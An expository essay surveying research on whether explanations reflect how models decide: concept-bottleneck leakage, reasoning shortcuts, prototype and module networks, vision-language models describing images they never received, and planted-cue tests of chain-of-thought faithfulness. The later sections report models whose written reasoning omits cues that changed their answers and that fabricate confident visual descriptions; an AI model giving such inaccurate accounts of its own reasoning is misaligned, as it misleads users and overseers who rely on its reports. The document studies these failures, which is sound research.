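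*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for trusting these models: all the information passes through the concepts, so the concepts should explain the prediction well. This follows only if the scores contain the information their names describe and nothing else. The photographer's watermark could still determine the label "kingfisher" if g raised the scores for "blue back" and "long bill" in response to it.

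Koh and colleagues tested a similar problem by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own type of background in training, so all robins might appear against the sky, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the species wrong and the joint concept model 48.2%. Many species share a concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background a less useful clue to the concept than to the species. Still, the concept model's error was more than twice its error on the original photographs. Any errors the backgrounds caused must have come through the concept scores, because the model predicts the label from those scores alone.

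### Extra information in the scores

Researchers use the term "leakage" when a concept score contains information about the label, or about other concepts, that the true concept doesn't. In an invented example, a model has to tell kingfishers from blue jays using only one concept, "blue back". All the birds have blue backs, so the true concept can't separate them. But the model can give kingfishers a score of 0.93 and blue jays 0.99, and output "kingfisher" whenever the score is below 0.96. It then gets every concept and every label right. The explanation "kingfisher, because of the blue back" cites a score that did determine the label, but the birds were separated by a small difference in that score, which could have come from anything in the picture.

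*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for the knee X-rays. It compares models trained with a single concept each to a predictor that received the concept's true value. For one concept, the predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80, but the jointly trained model had an error of only 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. The model's score for that concept must therefore have contained a good deal of information about the rest of the knee. Independently trained models did about as well as the true concepts, so they showed little sign of leakage.

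Joint training encourages leakage, because extra information in the scores reduces the label error. However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in sequential training too, where g is trained without the label. They trained g on the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every picture. They then trained f to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. f was right 69% of the time, although the true concepts would have allowed only guessing, which is right 50% of the time.

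The scores were informative because they reflected how close a picture was to counting as a four or a five. A nine probably looks more like a four than a zero does, so its "is a four" score would be a little higher, and f can learn from such differences.

Leakage gets worse if the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two of them. The true values of those two concepts predict the label with an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

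Converting the scores to yes-or-no values removes the decimals. If f also learns only from true concepts, it cannot learn from extra information in g's predictions. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, made by dividing the data at random, captured more about the pictures than one might expect. A model can therefore be accurate with concepts that would explain nothing to a person.

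*Concept Flow Models* (2026) presents a proof that if d numbers describe each picture and are enough to separate the classes, random concepts will usually keep the classes separable once their number is proportional to d. As a remedy, it arranges the concepts in a tree and gives each of the m branching points its own small set, so that about m times as many random concepts would be needed to separate the classes. This makes random concepts less useful, though a sensibly named concept could still respond to something other than what its name describes.

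### Measuring leakage

High accuracy on concepts doesn't rule out leakage, as the blue jays show. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore measure it with information theory. The mutual information I(a, b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y before anyone looks at the concepts. For a concept with true value cᵢ and score ĉᵢ, the concepts-task leakage is

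CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

With equal numbers of kingfishers and blue jays, H(y) is one bit. The true concept "blue back" provides no information about the label, while the score provides the whole bit, so CTL is 1, its highest value. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares the information two scores share with the information the two true concepts share.

Parisini and colleagues checked these measures against the effect of replacing every score with the true concept. In the invented example, this sets every score to 1, and the model calls all the kingfishers blue jays. One of two models they trained on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes failed almost as badly. Both models had an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and on labels. With the true concepts in place, one was as accurate as a label predictor trained on those concepts, but the other's accuracy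 was 0.674 lower. Their training differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.84. Leakage fell as λ increased, but never to zero, and when λ was above about 10 the models often learned the label poorly. Leakage also came from scores that could hold more detail than the concepts needed, missing concepts, and a label predictor too simple for the true relationship.

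A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model explains itself faithfully. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports one such score, CTL, for four types of model, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523, and two types with richer concept representations scored 0.0982 and 0.1084. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.0017 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts may not explain its labels at all.

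### When correcting a concept makes the label worse

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop treating all leakage as a defect. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be inaccurate. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unnamed numbers in its bottleneck was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the concepts almost as well as the first model.

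The larger model also responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga achieved this by adding a term to the training objective that measures the label error after all the concept scores are replaced with true values. This rewards the model for keeping the additional information in the unnamed numbers and using the concept scores as intended. On average, about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same as in the independently trained model, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points.

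That is good evidence that the larger model uses the 22 concepts in much the same way, but it doesn't show much about the 500 unnamed numbers. Their weights could each be small and still add up to more than the top five. These numbers presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and an explanation in terms of concepts leaves them out.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing. This seems wrong about faithfulness. If the smaller model uses only the 22 concepts, they account for the label it outputs, even when that label is wrong, although they can't account for the bird's true species.

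A user will rarely check every concept, and correcting only some of them can make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a model outputs "kingfisher" if it finds a blue back or a long bill. A photograph shows a kingfisher from behind with its bill hidden. The model misses the blue back and wrongly reports a long bill, but its label is still right. If a user corrects only the bill, the model has no evidence left for "kingfisher" and changes its answer. Correcting the blue back as well restores the right label.

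Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study this over whole datasets. For a set S of corrected concepts, they define the harm as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average label error after the corrections and R(∅) the error with none. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. The unnamed part should contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information should be in the component that a correction changes. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be as large as one likes even if a model meets the latter condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to the former. The proof constructs such cases and doesn't tell us how common they are.

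In their experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga's training term reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some of them. Adding a penalty for any increase in error as concepts are corrected made harm from partial correction much rarer and smaller, with similar accuracy. The penalty makes the model safer to correct, but it doesn't ensure that each score contains only information about the concept it is named for, because Parisini and colleagues found that in some model types, models with more leakage can respond better to corrections.

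### Does a concept come from the right part of the picture?

A concept score may have no leakage and still depend on the wrong part of the image. The score for "long bill" should depend on the bill, but nothing in the training objective requires this.

Margeloiu and colleagues computed heat maps for individual concepts in the bird model. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. Furby and colleagues followed this up with layer-wise relevance propagation and measured the distance between each map's brightest point and the bird part named in the concept. The average distance was around 100 pixels in pictures 299 pixels wide, and about a third greater with integrated gradients. For one photograph of a wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked nearly the same.

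They measured these distances on an independently trained model that predicted 96.85% of the concepts correctly. Independent training protects best against leakage, so avoiding leakage evidently does not make g rely on the right part of the input.

The annotations are a likely explanation. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concepts, by majority vote, to remove errors in the original annotations. A kingfisher is therefore labelled as having a long bill even when its bill is out of view. Furby and colleagues point out that male and female mallards also have identical annotations, though they look quite different. A network that read each attribute from the picture would be marked wrong on such birds. It would be more accurate if it recognised the species from the whole bird and then filled in the attributes that go with it. If the network does this, g identifies the species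 before it produces any concepts, and the explanation gives the steps in the wrong order.

Heat maps are weak evidence for this because many fail when they are tested themselves, and Margeloiu and colleagues concede that the maps may be poorly suited to concepts. A more direct test would be to paint over the bird's bill and see whether the score for "long bill" falls. Furby and colleagues recommend removing concepts from the input like this but leave it for later work.

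### The right rule with the wrong concepts

Some systems replace the trained label predictor with a rule written by people. A neural network detects the concepts, and a logic program applies the rule. Because the rule is fixed, it can't learn to exploit odd decimals in the scores, but the network can still learn the wrong concepts if it learns them only from the labels.

Take a driving system with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its training pictures come with the correct action, "stop" or "go", but no one has marked the pedestrians or the lights. Suppose the network learns the two concepts the wrong way round:

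| What is in the picture | What the network reports | Action under the rule | Correct action | Concepts correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Yes |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | No |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | No |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Yes |

The model gets the action right in all four cases but the concepts right in only two. Adding more pictures of these four kinds would not correct the mistake, because the training error is already zero. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The model satisfies the rule and the labels, but the meanings of its concepts do not match their names.

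The explanation "stop, because there is a pedestrian" is then only partly faithful. The system did apply the rule to a value called "pedestrian", and changing that value would have changed the action. But the value came from a red light, which someone who checked only the logic would miss.

The swap causes trouble only when someone uses the concepts for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues consider an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, so its rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian". With the concepts swapped, the ambulance would stop at a red light when the crossing was empty and drive on at a green light when someone was crossing.

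Marconato and colleagues count how many ways of reading the concepts would fit the training data. In this example, the network must report "neither" for a picture with neither, or the rule would say "stop". For each of the other three kinds of picture, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both. That gives

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

readings, of which 26 are shortcuts. The count doesn't tell us which of them training will find, only that the labels can't tell them apart.

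They identify four conditions behind shortcuts: the rule, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. Changing any of these can reduce the number of shortcuts.

Annotating some concepts rules out incorrect readings. If the training data include the correct concepts for pictures with only a pedestrian, 9 readings remain. Adding the concepts for pictures with only a red light leaves 3, and adding them for pictures with both leaves only the correct one. A second task also helps. If each picture also came with the correct action for the ambulance, 4 readings would remain. The complete swap would no longer be possible, but the network could still misreport the light whenever a pedestrian was present.

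The network's design can eliminate the problem in this small example. Suppose one detector receives only the part of the image showing the crossing, and another receives only the part showing the traffic light. Both have to output "no" when there is nothing to stop for. When there is only a pedestrian, the light is still green, so the traffic light detector outputs "no" and the crossing detector has to output "yes". The same argument applies when there is only a red light, which leaves only the correct reading.

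Real scenes are harder to divide up. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Marconato and colleagues describe detailed concept annotation as the only reliable remedy for reasoning shortcuts, but an expensive one. They propose combining several networks so that the system reports low confidence in concepts that the labels don't settle. If one network labels pedestrians and red lights correctly and another swaps them, their disagreement is a useful warning. The shortcut remains, but the explanation improves because the system can report that it detected a reason to stop but can't tell which.

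Concept bottleneck models have even more freedom if f learns its own rule. The network could report "pedestrian" whenever the crossing is empty, and f could learn to map "no pedestrian" to stopping. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues extend the theory to these models and find that existing methods often fail to recover the intended concepts and rule, even with several remedies combined.

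### Prototypes and modules

Names needn't be words. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that explains a label by pointing to similar patches in training pictures. The network learns a set of prototypes for each species, each of which corresponds to a patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular kingfisher. For a new picture, it calculates the distance D between each prototype and each patch, using the network's internal features, and converts it into a similarity:

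similarity = log((D² + 1) / (D² + ε))

where ε is a very small number. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and adds these up, with weights, to get a score for each species. The comparisons on display are therefore the ones that produced the label.

But "looks like" here means a small distance between internal features, and two patches can be close in those features without looking alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that small, deliberately designed changes to a picture led Chen and colleagues' network to match patches with nothing visible in common. Even ordinary JPEG compression could distort its comparisons. The network still used these similarity scores, so the sum remained exact, but the scores don't measure how similar the patches look to a person.

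Neural module networks have a similar problem with the names of their steps. To check the statement "all the dogs are black" against a picture, such a network might run one module to find the dogs, another to select the black ones, and a third to compare the numbers. The list of modules is an accurate record of the reasoning only if each module does what its name says. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, compared the modules' actual outputs with the outputs their names imply. The two often differed, even when the final answer was right. For example, the "find" module might mark the wrong regions, and a later module could learn to compensate.

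Training the network on the correct intermediate outputs made the modules much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy. Using simpler modules also improved faithfulness. A counting module that can only add up the probabilities it receives can do little to correct earlier mistakes, so the modules before it have to perform their own steps correctly.

### Motions, objects and scenes in a video model

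*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents DANCE, a concept bottleneck model that recognises actions in videos and is designed to keep movement separate from surroundings. Heat maps for a baseball swing may highlight the player without showing whether the model responded to the twist of the body or the shirt.

DANCE uses motion, object and scene concepts to recognize actions. The motion concepts are short sequences of stick-figure poses, which a program extracted from training videos and sorted into groups. For objects and scenes, the researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, what usually appears with each action. They had a vision-language model score how well each phrase matched each training video, so no person annotated the concepts. A layer on top of a pretrained video network learns to predict these concepts, and a weighted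 sum of the predictions gives the action. DANCE was slightly more accurate than a comparable model without concepts on two of four datasets and slightly less accurate on the other two, by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful to the model's reasoning because predictions have to go through the concepts. They also cite a user study in which participants chose the explanation that better helped them understand why the model had predicted the action. More than 70% of responses favoured DANCE over each of three other methods. But the participants couldn't see what the model had done, so the study is evidence of plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, rather than faithfulness.

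Another part of the study comes closer to testing the names. Participants saw a motion concept next to the six clips that activated it most strongly, and rated how well they matched. The average rating was 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for motion concepts that GPT-4o had put into words. This suggests that the pose sequences describe those clips well. However, six clips of people swinging golf clubs probably all show grass too, so a concept that responded to the grass might have received the same rating.

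Playing a video backwards avoids this difficulty, because the objects and the scene stay the same. DANCE labelled one clip "bowing" when it was played forwards and "burpee" when it was played backwards, and the leading motion concepts changed to ones that resembled standing up. At least for this clip, the label depended on the order of the frames.

The best evidence for the motion concepts may come from an experiment that had a different purpose. Lee and colleagues tested DANCE on videos with altered backgrounds and noticed that a relevant motion concept was active for volleyball spikes but had zero weight for that action. They changed the weight to 1 by hand, which corrected 98 labels and introduced one new error. The concept had evidently stayed active for the right videos without their usual backgrounds.

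The object and scene concepts have less support. In one case DANCE mistook a cricket shot for a table tennis shot, and switching off the concept "table tennis club" corrected the label. The correction confirms that the concept's score contributed to the mistake, which the weighted sum already guarantees, but it doesn't show that the model had detected anything like a table tennis club. DANCE learned from scores that rate each video as a whole, so the score for "bench" could be high for a video that merely looks like weightlifting. A simple test would be to remove the bench from the picture and check whether the "bench" score falls.

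The final layer also learns from predicted scores rather than true concepts, and Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in this arrangement without joint training. The main paper reports no measure of leakage. CTL would be hard to apply because it requires each concept's true value, and for objects and scenes DANCE has only the vision-language model's estimates.

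## Do the written reasoning steps of vision-language models report how they decided?

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which has to compute its label from the concepts it displays, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning need not compute its answer from what it writes. If a user asks it to name the bird in a photograph, it may write that the back is blue and the bill long, add that kingfishers have both features, and answer "kingfisher". These steps, written before or with the answer, are called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A trace mixes provenance evidence and semantic justification, often without marking which statements come from the picture and which from background knowledge.

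### How the picture and the trace enter one network

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of vision-language models. A vision encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and a learned projection converts these into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, with the image tokens first. It adds the reasoning trace and the answer one token at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it.

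Let v be the picture, q the question, t₁ to tₙ the tokens of the trace, and a the answer. The probability of a whole response is

P(t₁, …, tₙ, a | v, q) = [Π P(tᵢ | v, q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)] × P(a | v, q, t₁, …, tₙ)

The last factor contains the trace, so changing a written step can change the answer. But it also contains v and q, so the network can get "kingfisher" directly from the image tokens or the wording of the question, regardless of the written steps. The steps also have unstated causes. The words "blue back" may come from the image tokens for the bird's back, a question that mentions kingfishers, or the photographer's watermark.

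An experiment in *Beyond What They Say* by Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) shows how a trace can influence the answer even when its reasoning contributes little. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, 50 questions about recoloured photographs, with misleading hints in both the picture and the text. When the model continued from the trace it had written under the hints, it got 3 answers right. When the researchers substituted the trace it had written for the same question without hints, it got 30 right. It got 38 right when they simply suggested the answer it had given without hints. When they edited the trace written without hints so that it no longer identified the answer, the model got only 1 right.

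So the text did affect the model's answer, apparently because the text stated an answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues caution that the edited traces contained mostly general strategies, so more informative visual steps might have helped.

### Descriptions of pictures that no one supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures without attaching any. They use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that the model never received, as distinct from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model might add a false detail when describing a real picture.

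The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, from X-rays to number plates. One prompt was "Identify the bird species in this photograph," but no photograph was supplied. Gemini 3 Pro still answered that it was a red-shouldered hawk, citing rusty bars across the breast and chequered flight feathers. Its explanation included both visual features and knowledge of the species. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that was also missing, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail.

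The models tested included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Evaluations commonly instruct models to base their statements on the visual evidence, but adding this instruction raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

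GPT-5 judged the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The rates come from tests through developer APIs. In chat interfaces, the models detected the missing image more often, until the researchers added a line such as "Number of attachments: 1".

A similar line was used in a medical experiment, where Gemini 3 Pro was asked to describe five types of non-existent image, 200 times each. Taken together, diagnoses of disease were more common than normal findings and refusals. The prompt falsely stated that the model had an image, which makes the result less surprising. But software could easily create the same situation if an upload failed and the message still listed an attachment.

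### How much of a benchmark score needs the picture?

Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Gemini models on six standard collections of questions about images or videos, again without the visual input. They define a model's mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The four models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Average scores on the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

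Some of this is luck, because a model can guess the right option. The paper gives enough figures to allow for guessing in the case of GPT-5.1, if every question has the stated number of options:

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 4 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
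| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 5 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 5 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |

After this correction, GPT-5.1 still keeps about half of its advantage over guessing when there are no pictures.

Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. With this warning, it did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers suggest that a model answering as if it had an image can exploit patterns in the question that it doesn't use when told to guess, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. The warning came at the end of a prompt that still referred to an image, and it also asked for a written reason, so something other than the word "guess" may have lowered accuracy.

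They then trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen test questions, it outperformed all the large multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its training questions came from the same benchmark, so the result is stronger evidence about patterns in those questions than about reading X-rays.

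Asadi and colleagues found the model's explanations comparable to the benchmark's own, and in some cases indistinguishable from them. This model cannot take images as input, so every visual detail it wrote came from associations in text. A convincing description of an X-ray is therefore not evidence that a model used the image.

### Does the same answer mean that the picture went unused?

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's responses with and without the picture. If removing the picture makes no meaningful difference to its outputs, they write, the system is by definition not grounding its reasoning in the picture. They don't claim that models never use images. Their rule is about the distribution of many responses, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a single answer.

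A vision-language model may be able to reach the same answer from either the picture alone or its prior alone, where the prior is what the model expects from the question and its background knowledge. For example, it could use either one to answer "What colour is this kingfisher's back?"

| How the model answers | Original photograph | No photograph | Photograph with the back recoloured red |
|---|---|---|---|
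| From the wording alone | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| From the picture, or from the wording if there is none | Blue | Blue | Red |

Recolouring the photograph can tell these models apart, but removing it can't, just as covering one of two redundant features can't show that a detector ignores it. If a model answers "red" after the recolouring, that shows only that the picture can override the prior. The model might still have taken its original answer, "blue", from the wording, and use the picture only when it clearly contradicts the wording.

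There is some evidence that models use a picture more than their behaviour without one suggests. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with three kinds of unsuitable picture. An automated judge recorded a mirage unless the response pointed out the problem or described what the wrong picture showed. The mirage rate was 73.9% for blank pictures, 37.5% for a wrong picture of the same type (such as another chest X-ray), and 23.7% for a picture of a different type. The judge tended to record more mirages than human reviewers did, so the true rates are probably lower.

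Questions for which the prior leads to a wrong answer give better evidence. Asadi and colleagues produced a set of these with B-Clean, a procedure intended to make benchmarks fairer. They removed every question that any of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the picture, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. With the pictures restored, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 67.1% of the remaining questions in MMMU-Pro, 41.1% in MedXpertQA-MM and 15.4% in MicroVQA.

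Asadi and colleagues present these figures as a drop from the original scores. But GPT-5.1 had got all these questions wrong without the pictures, so most of its correct answers on MMMU-Pro must have depended on them. The microscopy result supports their concern, because 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. One plausible reason is that the model often still gave the wrong answer suggested by the text when it had the picture.

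The procedure gives no information about the questions it removed. The picture may have determined the answers to some of them and played no part in others.

### Are there two kinds of mirage?

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for mirages inside the network while a picture was present. They had each model answer every question with and without the picture, then labelled the response given with the picture. They labelled it mirage-like if the two answers matched and their wording was similar (cosine similarity between word counts above 0.7). They labelled it non-mirage-like if the response without the picture expressed uncertainty or said that an answer was impossible. They set aside the remaining cases as ambiguous.

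To keep the classes comparable, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in four ways. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not. Such a pair had the same picture and nearly the same question, so the label could not be predicted from the topic.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from a network's internal activations. A linear probe used the activations recorded with the picture. A difference probe used those activations minus the ones recorded without the picture. For comparison, a third classifier used only the words of the response. The classes were equal in size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results below are for the paired questions and the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of the network updates.

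| Model | Classifier | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Words of the response | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Linear probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Difference probe | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Words of the response | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Linear probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Difference probe | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

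The difference probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe may be detecting little more than how similar the two responses are. The label depends on that similarity, and the probe receives the difference between their activations.

The linear probe avoids this problem because it receives only activations recorded with the picture present. But the label it predicts depends on what the model would write without the picture, not on whether the model used the picture it had. When either the picture or the prior alone would be enough to produce a response, that response can be labelled "mirage-like" even if the picture produced it. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their label as a behavioural proxy and their findings as correlational.

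They also propose two mechanisms for mirages, which they call textual bias and a spurious image. In textual bias, the model ignores the picture and answers from patterns in text. With a spurious image, it forms a false visual representation and answers as if that were the picture. For example, answering "kingfisher" because the question mentions diving for fish would be textual bias. If the question only asks for the species and the model internally represents a blue bird that isn't there, that would be a spurious image.

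Their argument starts from the fact that the probes did best on VQA-RAD. According to GPT-5-mini, 98% of the questions behind mirage-like responses on that benchmark were impossible for a person to answer without the picture, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how far the question's text helps a model towards the correct answer a*:

PHI = log P(a* | question) − log P(a* | "What is the answer?")

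The average for Ovis was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. If the logarithms are natural, the wording of a typical MMMU-Pro question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable, but the wording of a typical VQA-RAD question made it less probable. They conclude that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve spurious images, and that the other benchmarks mix the two mechanisms, so a single probe gives unclear results on them.

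The figures fit this account, but they don't show that any network contains a false image. The text-only X-ray model wrote visual descriptions without any visual machinery, so a model doesn't need a false image to write a detailed description. Accuracy didn't improve when separate probes were trained on questions that seemed to need the picture and questions that didn't. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave the causal test to later work. It would involve altering the supposed image inside the network and checking whether the description and answer change accordingly.

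### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Suppose the training data contain many questions about the colour of a kingfisher's back, the answer is "blue" 95% of the time, and the picture always settles it. A model that reads the pictures can reduce its error to zero. One that ignores them and learns the proportions will have an average error of only 0.29 bits, compared with one bit if two colours were equally common. In general, the difference between the lowest error possible with and without the picture is

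I(A; V | Q)

This is the information that the picture V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. When the question alone nearly determines the answer, training hardly rewards the model for using the picture.

Standard training data also don't include questions with missing or mismatched pictures, so the model isn't taught how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it responds by averaging over the pictures that usually accompany such a question. This resembles the spurious images that Ben-Levi and colleagues propose, and both are assumptions about the mechanism.

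Their remedy, TIDE, has two stages. One trains the projection to match a question with the right picture rather than with wrong ones. The other trains the language model on each question paired with four pictures: its own, a blank one, a wrong one of the same type, and one of a different type. The model has to answer when given the question's own picture and decline otherwise.

The mirage rate fell in all 15 training runs that applied TIDE to ten open models, some of them trained several times. It started between 45.0% and 88.2% and ended between 2.9% and 18.1%. The pictures used in training seem to matter more than practice at refusing. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on valid pictures raised its rate from 44.7% to 96.4% on a development set, and training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures resulted in a rate of 77.3%.

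The averages for four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the method works best:

| Picture shown with the question | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong picture of a different type | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong picture of the same type | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The model also declined to answer more often when the picture was right, in 14.8% of cases, up from 2.6%. In one run, another model, InternVL3-8B, declined to answer 44.3% of valid questions.

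A model that declines to answer when the picture is blank has responded to something about the picture, but it may not use the picture to answer the questions it accepts. It could check that it has a chest X-ray and then answer from the question's wording. The table is compatible with this, since the model did worst when the wrong picture was of the right type. So a low mirage rate makes a trace less likely to describe a picture that isn't there, but it doesn't show that a trace about the right picture gives the real reason for the answer.

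### Planting a cue and looking for it in the trace

Mirage studies remove the image. Other experiments add a cue that should be irrelevant, such as a hint recommending one of the options. If the answer changes, researchers know that the cue influenced it and can check whether the trace mentions the cue, even if they don't know the rest of the model's process.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this method on text-only language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they arranged worked examples so that the correct answer always came first. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied the same question in 2025, using models trained to reason at length. According to a summary by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, both studies found that cues can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning.

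Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the method to pictures. They used 100 questions about which of two marked objects was closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint printed on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. Each question had two versions, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. When a model's answer followed the cue in both, GPT-4.1 classified the reasoning trace by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or left it out.

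Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned the cues far more often than other models. Ordinary models and those trained on examples of reasoning almost never mentioned them. Even the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned box thickness or position.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge using a cue when doing so seems reasonable. They compared two photo collections in which a misleading feature often accompanies the label. When classifying birds as water birds or land birds, all the models acknowledged at significant rates that they had used the background. When judging whether celebrities had blond hair, none acknowledged using gender, though many mentioned it. This comparison is weaker than the experiment with paired questions,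 because the helpful and misleading cases used different photographs. The gap in accuracy between those cases suggests that gender influenced the answers overall, but no one changed the gender in a photograph to see whether the answer changed.

In some traces, the model reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other, sometimes without mentioning the cue. A reader could at least notice that something was missing, but these abrupt switches happened less often with visual cues.

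Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked whether models that mention cues more often are also better at resisting them. In one task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of an eight-sided polygon. The researchers took 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues and added marks to the picture that suggested a wrong answer. The model followed the marks in 44 scenes and mentioned them in 4 of those. When a written hint also suggested the wrong answer, the model made 49 errors and mentioned at least one of the cues in 43 of them.

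By the usual count, the traces had become much more faithful to how the model decided, even though the answers had become worse. Of the 49 traces, 35 mentioned only the written hint, 3 only the marks and 5 both. So 41 didn't mention the marks, although the marks alone had been enough to change most of the answers. Some of those traces may not have left out anything that affected the answer, because the written hint could have been sufficient once it was there.

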